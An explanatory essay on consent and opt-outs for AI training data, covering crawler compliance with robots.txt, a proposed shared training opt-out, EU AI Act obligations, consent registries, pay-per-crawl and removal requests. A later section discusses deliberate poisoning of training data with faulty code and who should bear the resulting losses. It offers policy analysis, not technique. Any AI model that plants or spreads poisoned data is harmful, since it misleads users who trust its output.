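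Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, finds that robots.txt works for crawlers that gather training data or build search indexes, but that most programs that fetch a page at a chatbot user's request ignore it. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, describes data showing that ChatGPT's fetcher visited sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI can argue that the fetcher does roughly what the user's own browser would do. A site owner who objects has to configure the server to block it.

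*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publishers' sites, and that only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, far more than the 4 × 50 × 24 × 30 = 144,000 needed for each company to check 50 sites every hour. The figure doesn't show whether the crawlers then followed the file's instructions. Hutiri and colleagues cite more worrying evidence, including a study in which crawlers obeyed less as the instructions became stricter.

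Artists often can't give the instruction. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but most had never heard of the file. Many artists also use hosting services that don't let them edit it. Our illustrator can edit hers because she runs her own site.

### One refusal for everybody

Website owners who wanted to stay in search results but out of training sets have had to name each company's training crawler separately. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a proposal to the IETF for a single robots.txt entry that refuses AI training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would support it too. Anthropic has begun to support it, and OpenAI promises to follow within months and Google in 2027, according to Abu-Fadel. Meta has made no commitment.

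Sasson (2026) warns in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that no existing rule in a site's file counts as this refusal, even one addressed to all crawlers. Microsoft is also retiring two older signals. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that sites relying on them will lose their Microsoft opt-out in March 2027 unless they switch. An owner who doesn't read the trade press could therefore lose a refusal he has already made.

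Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition, objected that the proposal treats silence as permission. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called it "window dressing" because the four companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. Bannister's objection matters more, because an owner can refuse permission with a line of text and block Common Crawl in robots.txt, but can't stop a scraper that ignores the file from selling his pages to a developer that respects it.

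Kelley's proposal also overtook slower work on standards at the IETF. Cooper (2026) complains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the announcements left this work out. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (IETF, 2025) explains why it stalled. A group set up in January 2025 had meant to finish by September, but participants objected that AI is a technique, and that refusing it is like refusing the use of a particular programming language. Search engines, for example, use AI throughout. The group decided to let owners refuse particular purposes instead.

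The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) covers two purposes: training models that generate content, and search that links back to the source. It does not define what silence means, and it lets whoever receives a refusal choose whether to follow it. The group behind the draft had not reached consensus even on this.

EFF mainly fears that some countries will make such signals legally binding. Site owners could then block journalism, archiving and tools for disabled people along with AI training. The IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials* show that participants raised similar concerns about the open web and assistive technology. EFF was more sympathetic to refusals in 2023, when it argued that scraping for training was lawful but might still be rude, so a way to signal refusal was useful. Both positions make sense if obeying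 the signal is voluntary, but then the illustrator has no protection from a developer who ignores it.

Weak refusal signals also make the web less open, because site owners who can't rely on a narrow refusal block access more broadly. Reddit did this when it stopped the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages. EFF's objection is strong against a refusal of all automated reading but much weaker against one that covers only the training of generative models, since reporters and archivists seldom need to train them.

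### What European law requires

In the European Union, a properly made refusal already has legal force against commercial text and data mining. The EU's AI Act also covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind the leading chatbots. Anyone offering such a model in the EU must have a policy for finding and obeying these refusals, and must publish a summary of the training content.

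Companies can sign the European Commission's code to show how they comply. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers, and to respect other widely adopted machine-readable refusals. They must also name a contact for rights holders and handle complaints within a reasonable time. The Commission encourages, but does not require, companies with search engines to ensure that refusing training doesn't push a site out of search results, a risk many owners would hesitate to take.

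The robots.txt promise covers crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. The code contains no such promise for pages that third parties scraped on their own account, and only notes that copyright law still applies. Bannister's gap therefore exists in Europe too, although a photographer could still rely on copyright if a supplier ignored their refusal.

The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and access to models, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Anyone can report a suspected breach through an online tool (European Commission, *Commission starts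 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The illustrator's complaint about her forty pictures is unlikely to achieve much. Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office checks whether a company has a copyright policy and a training summary, but doesn't go through the training data work by work. The office would be more interested in server logs from hundreds of website owners showing that one company's crawler ignores robots.txt.

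It is also unclear which refusals count besides robots.txt. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a fragmented field of competing protocols, and IPTC recommends thirteen different techniques to publishers. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports a plan for an agreed list of protocols, reviewed at least every two years. According to Garrigues, the Hamburg ruling against the photographer Kneschke required a refusal that software can find, interpret and apply, and that ruling is now before Germany's Supreme Court. The EU's top court may not settle this soon, because Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised it to treat the questions about training in the Hungarian case as hypothetical.

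### Asking first

Copyright normally requires the copier to ask permission. Under an opt-out, which Hutiri and colleagues call "opt-in by default", the creator has to find every developer and every copy of her work, and a developer can use any copy she misses. The main objection to requiring permission is still that nobody can ask millions of people. So far, developers have mostly sought permission from large publishers and agencies, which can license many works in one contract.

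Hutiri and colleagues would apply consent to the use of a model rather than to its training. They object that consent to training makes an artist choose between accepting every later use of the model and giving up uses she might have welcomed. In their design, a registry records what each rights holder allows, and a work is available only if its rights holder has entered it. When a user makes a request, one program identifies the works and people named in it, and another checks the registry before the model generates anything.

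For example, a user might ask a program for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes's registry entry lets people use her voice with their own recordings but not to transform existing songs, so the program refuses and helps the user find a request she allows. If somebody used her voice with permission, the registry would record the use and she could be paid.

This would help our illustrator with the complaint that copyright law supports least, the imitation of her style. A stranger who typed her name would get nothing unless she had agreed. But someone who described her charcoal technique without naming her would pass the check, as would a hobbyist who fine-tuned an open model on his own computer. Hutiri and colleagues admit that they can't obtain consent for a general request such as "anime", that famous artists would benefit most, and that nobody has decided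 who should run the registry. They work at Sony AI, and Sony's music business owns many recordings that such a system could license. The design also doesn't settle whether a developer needs permission to train.

### Paying

Paying people would address the complaint about unpaid labour, but a fair price for one person's work may be too small to be worth collecting. Large publishers can negotiate licences, some of which now also cover pages that chatbots fetch while answering, but a person with a small website has nobody to bargain with.

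Pay-per-crawl schemes are meant to fix that. Cloudflare began testing one in July 2025. The server sends a crawler a price, and the crawler either agrees to pay or doesn't get the page. If the illustrator charged a cent for each picture, a crawler that took all forty would owe her 40 cents, which wouldn't make up for one lost commission. At the same price, the million visits Anthropic's crawler made to iFixit in a day would have cost $10,000. Charging by the visit therefore suits the tarpit owner, whose loss grows with the traffic, far better than it suits the illustrator.

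It also has the drawback that EFF identified. A price that a large developer barely notices could stop a student who wants to study a million pages. A site could give researchers free access, but it would have to know who they were, which raises the dispute about identification again.

### Removing work on request

Someone who learns years later that a company trained a model on her diary will want it taken out. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) explains why the developer may be unable to do this. Methods for making a trained model forget something often leave part of it behind or damage the model's other abilities. Requiring a developer to retrain a large model for every diary would be unreasonable, but the developer could delete the diary from its collection and leave it out of the next model.

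Even that requires a record of where each item came from. Longpre and colleagues found that developers bundle collections into larger ones and lose track of the original sources, so a company may not be able to find the diary. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it was developing Media Manager, a tool to let creators include or exclude their work. OpenAI had not released it by January 2025. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a former employee who said, "I don't think it was a priority."

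Copies make both removal and refusal harder. When a fan reposts the illustrator's drawing on another site, that site's robots.txt applies, and she can't edit it. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that robots.txt is incomplete for this reason. A cloak stays with the drawing when someone copies it, which may be why an artist would choose one over an opt-out she could make in a minute. Pinsent Masons reports that a study for the European Commission examined a registry of opt-outs, which would use technology that recognises a work even after people have renamed or reformatted it. Such a registry could apply her refusal to copies of the drawing, as long as developers checked it.

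### Who should bear the loss when poisoned data gets in?

Suppose faulty code from someone's site gets into a model. The developer spends $50,000 finding and removing it, and a programmer who trusted the model loses a week's work. Some people think the developer should bear the $50,000 cost because it took the code as it was. A customer can complain about a bad loaf because the baker sold it as bread, but the site owner didn't sell or promise the developer anything.

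This argument has an economic version. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That points to the developer, which knows it is copying from strangers and can protect every user with one check. The argument is weaker for small laboratories, and checking is more expensive than it sounds because the public filters don't catch well-written errors.

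Calabresi's test can also support blaming the person who planted the error. As the site's owner, he could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost by leaving the faulty code off his site. On this view, developers should pay for losses caused by honest mistakes in what they collect, since nobody else is better placed to catch them, and saboteurs should pay for the losses they cause deliberately.

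But a developer whose crawler ignored robots.txt could also have avoided the loss, at no expense, by staying out. A developer has a much stronger complaint if it obeyed every refusal and the code reached it through a supplier, or if the owner hid the code on pages that anyone was allowed to crawl.

The programmer could have avoided the harm only by distrusting a product that its maker had told her was useful. She knows who the developer is and will probably never find the owner, so it makes sense for the developer to compensate her first and then recover the money from the owner if it can. The EU's new product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, works roughly this way. It covers software, and a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm. However, it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data,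 which would leave out the programmer's lost week. A patient hurt by false medical advice is closer to what it covers, though courts would have to decide whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to withstand outsiders' attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article doesn't excuse the poisoner or settle who is liable when those measures fail. It also does little to protect the programmer, because an ordinary coding assistant isn't normally a high-risk system. A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's general model can't inspect the data that model was trained on, so it depends on the model's developer to have checked it.

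### If refusing worked

People who only want their work left out would lose most of their excuse for sabotage if they had a reliable way to refuse. It is hard to call damaging a model necessary when a line of text would keep their work out of it. Artists who don't control their own sites would need to be able to refuse too, and a refusal would have to cover reposted copies and data bought from other scrapers. Outsiders would also need a way to check whether companies obeyed, which is difficult while most training sets are secret. European law covers much of this, but no country yet has all of it working.

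Better refusals would also take an excuse away from developers. A company can now say that it misread an unusual notice or never saw it. Once every large developer has agreed to read a single entry, ignoring that entry can hardly be an honest mistake. McMahan thinks liability comes in degrees, so he would then allow sources to do more to stop the company. But this would justify only measures that affect the company at fault, and faulty code in a public archive would still affect developers that had honoured every refusal.

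The tarpit owner would gain less than the illustrator. The new entry governs how a company may use a page, so a crawler could still visit as often as before for search or some other purpose. His hosting bill would fall only if crawlers also obeyed the older rules about where they may go. A refusal also would not satisfy artists who want to be paid for what developers have already taken, or the members of Poison Fountain, who object to the models themselves.

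Poisoning may have added to the pressure on developers to offer opt-outs, and some poisoners may claim credit for them, but there is no evidence yet that it contributed. According to Cooper, the October announcements followed years of disputes in courts, standards bodies and public debate.
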